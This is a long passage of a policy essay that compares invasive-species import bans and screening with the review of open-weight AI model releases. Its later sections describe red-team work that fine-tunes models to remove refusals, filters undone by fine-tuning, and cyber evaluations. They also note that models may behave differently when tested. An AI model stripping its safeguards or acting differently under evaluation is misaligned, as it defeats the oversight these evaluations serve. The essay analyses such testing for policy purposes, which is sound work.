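Congress listed the zebra mussel in 1990, after it had arrived in ships' ballast water. Alexander finds that the listing appears to have done nothing to stop the mussel's spread, probably because nobody had ever imported it on purpose. A ban can stop deliberate imports, such as a pet dealer's order for a snake, but a ship's captain does not know which larvae are in the ballast tanks.

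The listing did cause trouble for a Texas water district that pumped from Lake Texoma, on the Oklahoma border. The lake met 28% of the water needs of residents in northern Texas, and the district's intake had cost over $100 million. A change to the state boundary in 2000 left part of the intake in Oklahoma, and in 2009 zebra mussels turned up in the lake. The Service then told the district that pumping would carry the mussels across a state line and violate the Lacey Act. Congress exempted the pumping in December 2012. A separate federal law, which the Coast Guard helps enforce, covers species that travel by accident.

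California now has a similar problem with the golden mussel, an Asian species that clogs water systems. According to Western Water's *Golden mussels tighten grip on California's water* (2026), the mussels appeared in the Sacramento-San Joaquin Delta in October 2024. In the Federal Register (2025), the Service nonetheless wrote on 10 January that golden mussels did not yet occur in US ecosystems, and proposed to list them "preemptively" along with Asian pond mussels and the marbled crayfish. Within two years of the Delta find, Western Water reports, golden mussels had spread through more than 500 miles of the state's waterways, as far south as San Diego. The California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Invasive Mussel News* (2026) confirmed the northernmost find so far, at the Port of West Sacramento, in June 2026.

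No known tool can remove golden mussels from a large body of water once they are established. *ICYMI* (2026), a 4 December press release from the Governor of California, announced another $22 million for work against invasive species in the state. An earlier listing might not have helped, because the Service named ocean shipping as one of the main ways the mussels could arrive.

Jewell and Fuller's success rate for early listings leaves out every invasion that begins while officials are preparing a rule. If the Service lists the golden mussel now, the mussel will count as a species listed after establishment, and the success rate for early listings will still be 100%.

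### A fast ban on snakeheads

Snakeheads are predatory fish from Asia and Africa that people in the United States bought live for food or kept in aquariums. The Service began studying them in 2001, after bullseye snakeheads turned up in southern Florida. In 2002 people found northern snakeheads breeding in a pond in Crofton, Maryland. According to Columbia University's *Introduced Species Summary Project*, a local man had ordered two live fish from a market in New York to make soup for his sick sister, but she recovered before they arrived. He kept them until they outgrew their aquarium, then released them into the pond.

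The Service skipped the usual 30-day wait and made its ban effective on the day of publication, 4 October 2002. Twenty-one commenters had asked it to ban only the large species that tolerate cold, of which there were at most five. The Service banned the whole family, partly because port inspectors would have had great difficulty telling the species apart.

The northern snakehead spread despite being listed. According to the Maryland Fishery Resources Office, officials exterminated the snakeheads in Crofton before the listing, but in 2004 people found more in the Potomac River, where they now breed. The Maryland Department of Natural Resources (2023) reports that the species has since reached every major river connected to the Chesapeake Bay, partly because people moved it. The Potomac fish may have come from releases before the ban, and an import rule could not undo those releases.

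Jewell and Fuller's 100% success rate depends on counting the northern snakehead among the 19 species that were established before they were listed. That is debatable, because the known breeding population in Maryland was already dead when the species was listed. Counting the snakehead as listed before it was established would lower the rate only to 99.7%, but the exception would be a species the government had tried especially hard to stop.

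The damage has also been smaller than people feared. The Maryland Department of Natural Resources now considers the early predictions of widespread ecological devastation unwarranted, though it warns that harm may take time to appear. A regulator who acts before the evidence is complete will sometimes overestimate the danger. Successful exclusions cannot reveal those mistakes, because nobody learns what the excluded animals would have done.

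### Where a ban list works best

The cases suggest that listing works best for an animal that has not yet arrived and that somebody would have to import deliberately. Alexander similarly argues that inspectors can enforce a ban on intentional imports at the port of entry but have little chance of catching people who move a species within the country. She quotes a federal carp expert who warned that a single person is enough to spread the fish, even if nearly everyone else hates them. She also found no published court decision on a prosecution under the injurious-wildlife provision, so there is little evidence of how well criminal penalties deter people.

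Listing a whole group helps when its members look alike or when buyers could switch from one to another. It has greater drawbacks when the group includes harmless animals that people want, which was the complaint of hobbyists who kept small tropical snakeheads.

An early ban is also easier to pass when few people earn money from the animal. In its 2025 proposal, the Service expected the economic effect of banning the mussels and the crayfish to be negligible because hardly anyone traded them. But the benefit of such a ban is harder to prove, since an animal that nobody imports may stay away without a law. Similarly, a regulator who listed only the kinds of AI model that no developer wanted to publish could report a perfect record without having prevented any releases. To learn whether the list worked, the regulator would have to estimate beforehand how likely each release was, and then follow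 similar models that it had left off the list.

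## How do countries that require approval first decide what to admit?

New Zealand and Australia reverse the Lacey Act's default by keeping out any species that is new to the country until someone gets it approved. The US Agriculture Department's system for plants falls between the two defaults. Officials in all three systems have to judge a species before it arrives, so they depend on predictions that are fairly often wrong.

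### New Zealand

New Zealand's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996* prohibits anyone from importing, developing, field-testing or releasing a new organism without approval. An organism counts as new if its species was not present in the country immediately before 29 July 1998, if it is genetically modified, or if its species has been eradicated from the country. The Act therefore covers organisms created in New Zealand laboratories as well as imported ones. An AI law with the same scope would cover models trained at home as well as foreign ones.

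Anyone who wants to import or release the organism must apply to the Environmental Protection Authority. The application must identify the organism, describe all its possible adverse effects on the environment, and report what certain other governments decided about it. The Authority can charge for the actual and reasonable cost of its work, so it depends less on the kind of budget that the US Fish and Wildlife Service lacked when it gave up its low-risk list in 1976.

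Some harms rule out approval however large the benefits. The Authority must refuse an organism that is likely to displace a native species significantly, or to do significant damage to natural habitats, human health or the country's genetic diversity. It must also refuse one that is likely to cause or carry disease, unless that is the purpose of the release. If an organism passes these tests, the Authority may approve it only if its good effects outweigh the bad. The Authority has to consider whether the organism could form an unwanted population, and how easy it would be to eradicate.

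The Authority may also refuse because it has too little information to assess the harm. By contrast, when the US Fish and Wildlife Service restricted salamander imports, it left out every genus that nobody had tested. If the Authority never reaches a decision, importing the organism remains illegal.

The Authority can also approve an organism after a rapid assessment if it is highly improbable that the organism would form a self-sustaining population, displace valued species, spread disease or do other harm. Genetically modified organisms aren't eligible for rapid assessment.

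A full approval has no conditions. Once it is granted, the species no longer counts as new, so anyone else may import it without another application under the Act. Approval of a genetically modified organism covers only organisms with the same modification. A similar rule for AI would require a separate review for each fine-tuned version of a model.

The Act also provides for two intermediate stages. The Authority can let an organism into a secure facility for research, public display or other purposes, even if it has refused to approve its release. It can also allow a field test if the people running it could retrieve or destroy the organism and its heritable material at the end. Hosting an AI model without releasing its weights is a similar intermediate stage.

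The other intermediate stage is conditional release. The Authority may require monitoring, limit who can use the organism, or set an end date. If it sets no date, the approval expires after five years at the latest, and the organism must then be disposed of unless somebody has obtained another approval. The New Zealand Government's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Amendment Bill* would simplify the route from conditional to unconditional release. Conditional release seems unlikely to work for weights that nobody can recall.

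### Australia

Australia admits live specimens only if they are on an approved list, according to the Department of Agriculture, Water and the Environment's *Application to amend the List of Specimens*. Part 1 of the list covers animals and plants that need no import permit under the national environmental law, and part 2 covers those that do. A person can apply to add a species, but it stays out until the government agrees, so in practice the burden falls on the applicant.

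Even when an animal is on the list, Australian officials must still assess the biosecurity risk of importing it, according to the Environment and Invasives Committee's *Australian List of Threat Categories of Non-indigenous Vertebrates* (2025).

Plants mostly go through a different office. The Australian Government's *List of Specimens taken to be Suitable for Live Import* (2015) counted any live plant as listed if it entered lawfully under quarantine law, except species covered by the treaty on trade in endangered wildlife. Quarantine officials therefore decided whether to admit a new garden plant. They use the weed questionnaire described below.

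An approved list can also contain mistakes, and species already on it get less scrutiny than those proposed for addition. In its *Supplementary submission Inquiry into the EP Reform Bills* (2026), the Invasive Species Council, an Australian campaign group, asked for periodic reviews of the principles behind import decisions and for a way to review species already on the list, including at the public's request. It also asked for public notice of import decisions and an explicit "negligible risk" standard.

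### Plants that wait for an assessment in the United States

The US Agriculture Department keeps a list of banned plants, but a plant can come off the list by passing an assessment. This category, called "not authorized pending pest risk analysis", took effect on 27 June 2011, according to the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS).

Anyone can suggest a plant for listing by sending in its name. APHIS's *Not Authorized Pending Pest Risk Analysis (NAPPRA)* describes two grounds for proposing to list it. One is evidence that the plant is itself a pest, if it is either not known to occur in the United States or under official control there. The other is evidence that the plant carries a pest and comes from a country that has recently exported little or none of it to the United States. The second ground does not restrict established trade, which probably reduces opposition.

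eCFR's *Taxa of plants for planting whose importation is not authorized* requires APHIS to publish its scientific evidence and accept comments for at least 60 days before it lists a plant. Once the plant is listed, an importer who wants it has to request a full risk analysis. APHIS carries out the analysis and may then let the plant in, with or without restrictions, or keep it out. In the meantime, researchers can apply for permits to import small quantities.

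| Rule | Who starts the process | Who has to make the case | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacey Act's injurious-wildlife provision | Fish and Wildlife Service or a petitioner | The Service | The animal may enter |
| US plants before listing | APHIS or anyone who suggests a plant | APHIS | The plant may enter under the general rules |
| US plants after listing | An importer who requests an analysis | The importer makes a detailed request, and APHIS does the analysis | The plant stays out |
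| Australia's live import list | A person who applies to add a species | The applicant, in practice | The species stays out |
| New Zealand's new organisms | The person who wants to import or release it | The applicant | The organism stays out |

The American plant rule lets officials block a plant on suspicion and postpone the expensive analysis until someone requests it. A similar rule for AI could suit a government with few AI specialists. But its comment period would be as much of a weakness as the Lacey Act's, because a developer could publish the weights before it ended.

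### Scoring a species before it arrives

Australia screens new plants regardless of their intended use because any of them could become a weed, as the Department of Agriculture explains in *Reasons for the weed risk assessment system*. Officials answer up to 49 questions about where the plant grows, its biology and ecology, and its undesirable traits. Each answer is worth between −3 and 5 points, according to *Relationship of alien species continues in a foreign land*, a study that applied the system to Australian *Banksia* shrubs in South Africa. Under the thresholds in *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator*, officials accept a plant that scores below 1, reject one that scores above 6, and evaluate the rest further.

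A plant can get a score even if botanists know little about it. The *Banksia* researchers scored plants with as few as ten answers. Many of the questions may be unnecessary, since *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways* (Lonsdale 2010) cites work that greatly reduced their number with little loss of accuracy.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service uses a shorter screen to help decide which animals deserve attention. Its staff look at whether a species has invaded anywhere outside its native range and how closely the climate where it lives matches that of the United States. A species with a record of invasion and a close climate match rates as high risk. If the evidence is thin or mixed, the rating is "uncertain". To ban a high-risk species, the Service still has to go through the full listing procedure.

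Hulme (2012), in *Weed risk assessment*, warns that even an improved questionnaire might predict no better than a simpler check of invasion history and climate match. But a species that nobody has ever moved has no invasion history, and a new AI model has no comparable record. Its reviewers would have to rely on tests and on what people had done with earlier models.

### How accurate is the screening?

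Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues compared tests of the Australian questionnaire in places as different as Hawaii, Florida and the Czech Republic (*Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies*, 2008). On average, the questionnaire correctly identified 90% of major invaders and 70% of non-invaders. In four of the tests, the researchers also used a second, shorter screen to settle doubtful cases. Gordon reported that this cut the share of species needing further evaluation from 27% to 10% (*Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*, 2008).

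Lonsdale gives several reasons to think that these tests make screening look better than it is. Researchers often test a system on an unnatural mixture of notorious weeds and obviously harmless plants, sometimes drawn from the same group of species they used to design it. The people answering the questions may already know which plants became weeds. They may also describe a plant as it grows in a country it has invaded, where it has escaped its natural enemies and looks more vigorous than it does at home. Some plants also take hundreds of years to become invasive, so a species counted as harmless today may become invasive later.

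*Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system* confirms that the tests differed in their mix of species and in how much evidence they required for an answer, but finds that such differences had relatively little effect on overall accuracy.

### Why most refusals are mistakes

Even if the published accuracy is right, most of the species the screen flags may be harmless. Suppose that importers propose 1,000 species and that 20 of them would do serious harm, a base rate of 2%. The screen catches 90% of the harmful ones, or 18. It also flags 30% of the 980 harmless ones, or 294. If officials refuse everything the screen flags, they turn away 312 species, of which under 6% would have done harm. They admit the other 688, of which two, or about 0.3%, will do harm.

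In general, if *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of harmful species that the screen catches and *f* the share of harmless species that it flags, the proportion of refused species that are harmful is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *d* at 90% and *f* at 30%, the result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | Share of refused species that are harmful | Share of admitted species that are harmful |
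|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 75% | 12.5% |

Officials learn more when the screen clears a species than when it flags one. The screen flags 90% of harmful species and 30% of harmless ones, so a flag triples the odds that a species is harmful, while a clean result divides those odds by seven (70% of harmless species are cleared, against 10% of harmful ones).

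The example treats every species that the screen fails to clear as refused, but in practice some of the 30% would only be waiting for further evaluation. If that were true of 98 of the 294 harmless species, officials would refuse 196 harmless species outright. The harmful share of refusals would rise to 8.4%, so most refusals would still be mistakes.

### When a mistaken refusal is worth the cost

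A high rate of false alarms does not make the screen useless, because wrongly refusing a plant usually costs much less than wrongly admitting one. If a species would bring a benefit *B*, would do damage *H* if it turned out to be harmful, and has a probability *r* of being harmful once officials have seen the screening result, they should admit it if

*B* > *r* × *H*.

The highest acceptable risk is *B* divided by *H*. *Cost-sensitive risk assessment for invasive plants in the United States* (2017), a set of slides published by the California Invasive Plant Council, estimates both amounts for the American plant trade. In the higher of its two sets of estimates, a new plant brings $410,000 in trade benefits and an invasion costs $9.32 million, so the highest acceptable risk is about 4.4%. By that standard, officials in the example are right to refuse the flagged species, which have a 5.8%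 chance of being harmful, even though more than nine in ten of them are harmless.

By the same figures, admitting all 1,000 species would bring benefits of $410 million and damage of about $186 million, for a net gain of $224 million. Refusing the species flagged by the screen would raise the net gain to $263 million, so the screen is worth about $39 million. Refusing every species would avoid the damage but bring no gain.

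However, if only ten of the 1,000 species were harmful, the screen would catch nine of them and flag 297 harmless ones. Refusing all 306 would avoid $84 million in damage but give up $125 million in benefits, so the country would do better to ignore the screen. The screen should change decisions only if between about 1.5% and about 24% of species are harmful. Below that range, refusing the flagged species would lose more in benefits than it avoided in damage. Above it, even the species that passed would be too risky to admit.

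The rule also needs a figure for *H*, which the questionnaire doesn't supply. Lonsdale notes that most weed assessments identify a hazard without estimating where the plant would be most abundant or how much harm it would do at that abundance.

### Should officials ignore the predictions?

Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune raised the base-rate problem in their 1999 paper *When to ignore advice*. Lonsdale restates their argument that if very few introduced species become pests, false alarms will far outnumber correct warnings, even when the screen is accurate. Whether to act on a warning then depends on how the harm from admitting a pest compares with the loss of a useful plant. He thinks the base-rate problem explains why some ecologists report impressive accuracy while others call prediction futile. Invasions also depend on the local environment and on chance, including how many times people introduce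 the species, and a list of the plant's traits leaves out much of this.

Keller, Lodge and Finnoff calculated in a 2007 study that Australia's plant screening brings a net economic benefit, even with low estimates of the damage from invasions. They put the screen's accuracy at nearly 90%. Lodge said people had feared that such programmes would shut out too many useful plants for each invader they stopped (*New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs*, 2006). *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* cites an economic analysis, probably by the same researchers, in which the system became profitable within a decade and would save up to 1.8 billion Australian dollars over 50 years. The delay makes sense because the country loses sales of a refused plant at once, while the damage from an invasion builds up slowly.

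There is also some evidence that screening animals pays off. UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows* reports an estimate that screening imported reptiles and amphibians across the United States would bring a net benefit of about $54,000 to $141,000 per species, assuming mid-range damage from the species that establish themselves.

The two sides disagree less than the title of the 1999 paper suggests. Smith and colleagues showed that a screen can be accurate and still not worth following, and Keller and colleagues found that Australia's is worth following given what weeds cost there. In the example above, whether to follow the screen depends on whether the base rate is 1% or 2%, which ecologists can't easily tell apart. Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung corrected the Australian system's results for the unusually high share of weeds in the data used to build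 it, and found that the estimated chance of a plant becoming a weed was highly sensitive to the assumed base rate. Pheloung had led the questionnaire's development, so this finding did not come only from critics.

Gordon, Flory and colleagues answered another critique, from 2015, in *Weed Risk Assessments Are an Effective Component of Invasion Risk Management*. Their co-authors included Keller and Lodge, but also Hulme, who had questioned the value of weed screening a few years earlier.

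For imported plants, the case for screening seems stronger than the case against it, provided that weeds cost many times what a typical new plant is worth. It is harder to say whether the same holds for AI models. The Cal-IPC analysis used a database of 4,953 non-native and native pest plants, 22.4% of them weeds, but even that did not directly measure the base rate among new imports. There are far fewer open-weight models, and the most capable ones are too recent to have much of a record.

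Suppose that publishing a model would bring $2 billion in benefits and that serious misuse would cost $100 billion, both measured against what people could already do with existing models. The highest acceptable probability of misuse would then be 2%. If reviewers could only estimate that probability as between 0.1% and 10%, they could not use the rule to decide whether to approve the release. They would need better evidence about the model, or a law such as New Zealand's that allows them to refuse when that evidence is missing.

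## What can tests before release show about an open-weight model?

Reviewers of an open-weight model would have to judge both what it does as released and what it could do after other people had altered it. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are much worse at showing that it lacks one, because someone may later find a better way to bring the ability out.

### Testing the altered model

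In 2025 OpenAI tested gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019, on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model scored about 0% because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy further, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the copy beat the experts' score of about 20%. The first score showed how the model would respond to an ordinary user, but it did not measure how much biology the model knew.

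Developers of open models have begun to accept this point. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging a model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. Five of the framework's eight contributors work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and three for Z.ai, the GLM developer formerly called Zhipu AI. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources close to the developer's own. The last two groups may be small, but they can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run.

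Suppose that *s*(*a*) is a model's score on a test of some dangerous ability after an alteration *a*, such as a particular course of fine-tuning. The worst case is then

*W* = the maximum of *s*(*a*) over every alteration that an attacker could afford.

Testers can try only a few alterations, so their highest score may be lower than *W*. Fine-tuning the model gets them closer to *W* than prompting the unmodified model, but a more skilful attacker could still score higher. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

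### OpenAI's attack on its own model

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before publishing the weights whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. In biology, OpenAI defines "High" as giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

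Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained two copies to perform as well as possible, one in biology with access to a web browser and the other in hacking.

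The biology copy improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below "High", on all but one of the internal biology tests, and it led on that one by one point. It also fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for that task. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 on these, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

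The researchers trained the hacking copy on 264 practice challenges, but its gain on the professional-level challenges kept for the final test was within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and more hacking practice didn't fix these problems. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would risk detection on a live system.

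OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either field, and the company published the weights. The test was much more demanding than counting refusals, and OpenAI's training methods were probably better than most attackers'. But OpenAI wanted to release the model, and the researchers acknowledge that they may not have brought out its full capabilities. Their training sets were fairly small, they gave the model only basic tools, and the hacking set contained no real, previously unknown software flaws.

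The conclusion also depends on o3 itself being safe. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 blog post, gives perhaps a 35% chance that a well-prompted o3 could significantly help amateurs make biological or similar weapons. Its author knew of no public test that could rule this out, and noted that o3 already outscored expert virologists on the best one available. If o3 could provide that help, the finding that gpt-oss was about as capable would not be reassuring.

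### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Fine-tuning can often restore an ability that a developer has only suppressed. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents on sensitive biology. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

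An automatic filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The stricter version discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text. In the milder version, a small AI classifier rechecked some of them and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

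The researchers measured sensitive knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for more dangerous information. A model could have scored 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version that didn't show the choices side by side. A permit office that used the original test could have mistaken good guessing for knowledge of biology.

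They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. This was a large improvement, but each attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, an attack would cost under $140, thousands of times less than the budget of OpenAI's imaginary attacker.

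Filtering also failed when the model could look things up: filtered models did well when the researchers included a passage with the answer in the question. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped prevent this. No combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model that depends on search may add little, since a person could use the same search tool.

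Results from other models are less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in gpt-oss's training, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. Halving the data may be too mild. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that a stricter filter worked at first on models trained on proteins rather than text. Models trained without viral proteins were worse at predicting their properties, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance, and even for the largest model this cost only about $80 in computing.

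*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a similar outcome for Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Other researchers fine-tuned it on such viruses and gave it a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Developers sometimes cite filtering to justify publishing weights, according to UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). A reviewer should therefore ask how hard it is to undo that model's filter and whether the missing data is easy to find.

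### What government testers have done

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested leading open-weight models. Their tests are more independent than OpenAI's, but they have mostly examined models in the form their developers released.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as a leading closed model from six months earlier. Z.ai had said the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private. Developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen, so a private test is a useful check on their claims.

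GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that required building working attacks on known software flaws, with no openly malicious purpose. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompts and users can remove the refusals altogether. AISI likewise made no special effort to improve the performance of the open models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimated their maximum ability slightly.

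The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be released. Moonshot launched it as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reports results from a public test in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target machine. The most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

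The institutes also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the most capable American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if somebody gave it initial access. They added that the simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

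Officials produced useful evidence within a week, but it covered only cybersecurity, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. To study thoroughly what an altered Kimi K3 could do, they would also have needed the weights or a service that let them fine-tune the model. A permit law would have to require developers to provide one or the other.

Hosted models are easier to review than open-weight models. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its external filters switched off rarely refused requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. This correction is much more effective in a hosted model, because users can't retrain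 it to undo the change. For an open-weight model, SecureBio would also have had to test whether the new refusals survived fine-tuning.

### How small increases add up

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what existing models and tools make possible. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the published gpt-oss. The altered version generally scored highest among the open models, but the researchers had not fine-tuned the others, so the comparison probably exaggerated its lead. The researchers judged the marginal risk to be small.

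The comparison makes sense for a single decision, because refusing a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available. It can fail over a series of decisions. Suppose a reviewer refuses a model only if it beats the best existing open model by more than four points on a test of dangerous ability, since a smaller difference might be noise. Ten models in a row could each win approval by scoring three points above the one before, and the tenth would score 30 points above the model the reviewer started with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase, and Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

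Real tests are noisy enough to matter. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the browser test in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later. Some of OpenAI's results had margins of error several points wide.

A reviewer can use marginal risk soundly by counting every increase, however small, and comparing it with the additional benefit of the same release. The increases then add up correctly across releases. Reviewers go wrong when they treat small increases as zero, or when they weigh a small additional risk against the whole benefit of a model even though existing models already provide most of that benefit. Two developers with similar models ready can also use each other as an excuse, each arguing that its own release will make no difference because the other is about to publish.

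Open-weight models have advanced in such a series. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025. By April 2026, DeepSeek V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed and trailed the American frontier by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. GLM-5.2 followed in June and Kimi K3 in July. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored 0% on a set of long hacking tasks described in Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models began to solve some of these tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later.

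Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether a series of releases has changed the level of ability at which they should stop publishing models. Their framework also sets absolute red lines, but it allows lighter testing for models that are much less capable than the best closed models. That could be a mistake once the best closed models are dangerous. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was well below that level and still completed a simulated attack.

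A fixed limit on dangerous ability would stop the gradual drift. But once a developer outside the regulator's reach has published a model above the limit, refusing similar models protects few people and deprives users of some benefit.

### Why a result ages

Reviewers test the same file that people will download, and that file does not change. But people can do more with it over time, so *W* can rise for years after a release and will rarely fall. In February 2025, for example, researchers published a set of just 1,000 worked examples for training a model to reason at length. Anyone could use the set to improve a model whose developer had tested and published the weights before such methods were widely available.

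New tools can have the same effect without any training. Chan and colleagues note that a model can do more with software that lets it plan, search and call other programs than it can alone. The wording of a prompt can also matter. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a short instruction from Z.ai about how to format answers. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might make gpt-oss more capable by training it further on the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

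Test results for hosted models also go out of date, in their case because the developer keeps adjusting the service. SecureBio now repeats its tests of how models respond to 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered about 37% of the harmless prompts at first and about 57% in early November 2026. A developer can correct a change for the worse in a hosted model. If a new method makes published weights more dangerous, however, a regulator can warn people but can't usefully withdraw the approval.

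The danger from a published model can also fall while its abilities grow. Software companies fix the flaws it can exploit, and better checks on DNA orders would make its biological knowledge less useful. Tse and colleagues treat society's resilience as part of the risk threshold, so the same model might be acceptable in one place or year and not in another.

Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer makes a material change to a model's training, tools or form of release. This would cover a move from a hosted service to open weights, but not improvements that outsiders make later, so a permit office would also need to retest old models with new methods. The office might then learn how much abilities typically rise after release and require a safety margin of that size for the next model.

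### What species screening has that model testing lacks

A new model has no equivalent of a species' record of invasion elsewhere, and the closest substitute is the record of a hosted model with similar abilities. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of hosted models to infer how people might misuse downloaded ones. This inference is imperfect because safeguards and monitoring discourage some attackers from using a hosted model at all.

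A developer could also host a model before releasing its weights, to build a record of how people use it. Z.ai let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Moonshot planned only 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights, which is hardly enough time to learn how criminals would use it.

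Testers can repeat an experiment on a model as often as they like, which matters because small trials give imprecise estimates. One success in ten attempts, as with Kimi K3, is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%. Ten successes in a hundred would narrow the range to roughly 5% to 18%.

Repeating a test reduces random error but not systematic error, which arises if the test measures the wrong thing or the testers do not know the best way to use the model. Tse and colleagues also report that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Unlike a quarantined plant, a model could therefore behave differently because it is being tested.

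### Does any test have a known error rate?

No test of an AI model seems to have a known error rate for predicting serious real-world harm. Botanists could estimate that the Australian questionnaire catches about 90% of major invaders because they already knew which plants had invaded. There is no comparable list of disasters for AI models. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats the first such attack as a future event and makes nine falsifiable predictions about it.

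The lack of disasters so far is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose reviewers had approved 30 models and none had led to a catastrophe. If each model had independently carried a 9.5% chance of causing one, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none. So this record could not rule out a risk of nearly one in ten per model, even if enough time had passed for any harm to appear.

Researchers can at least check whether models with high scores give people practical help. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the leading model got 43.8% of the questions right, compared with 22.1% for virologists working in their own specialities. But Chan and colleagues also describe a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making viruses. Access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their ability to complete them, though they made modest progress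 on some intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of biology tasks done on a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

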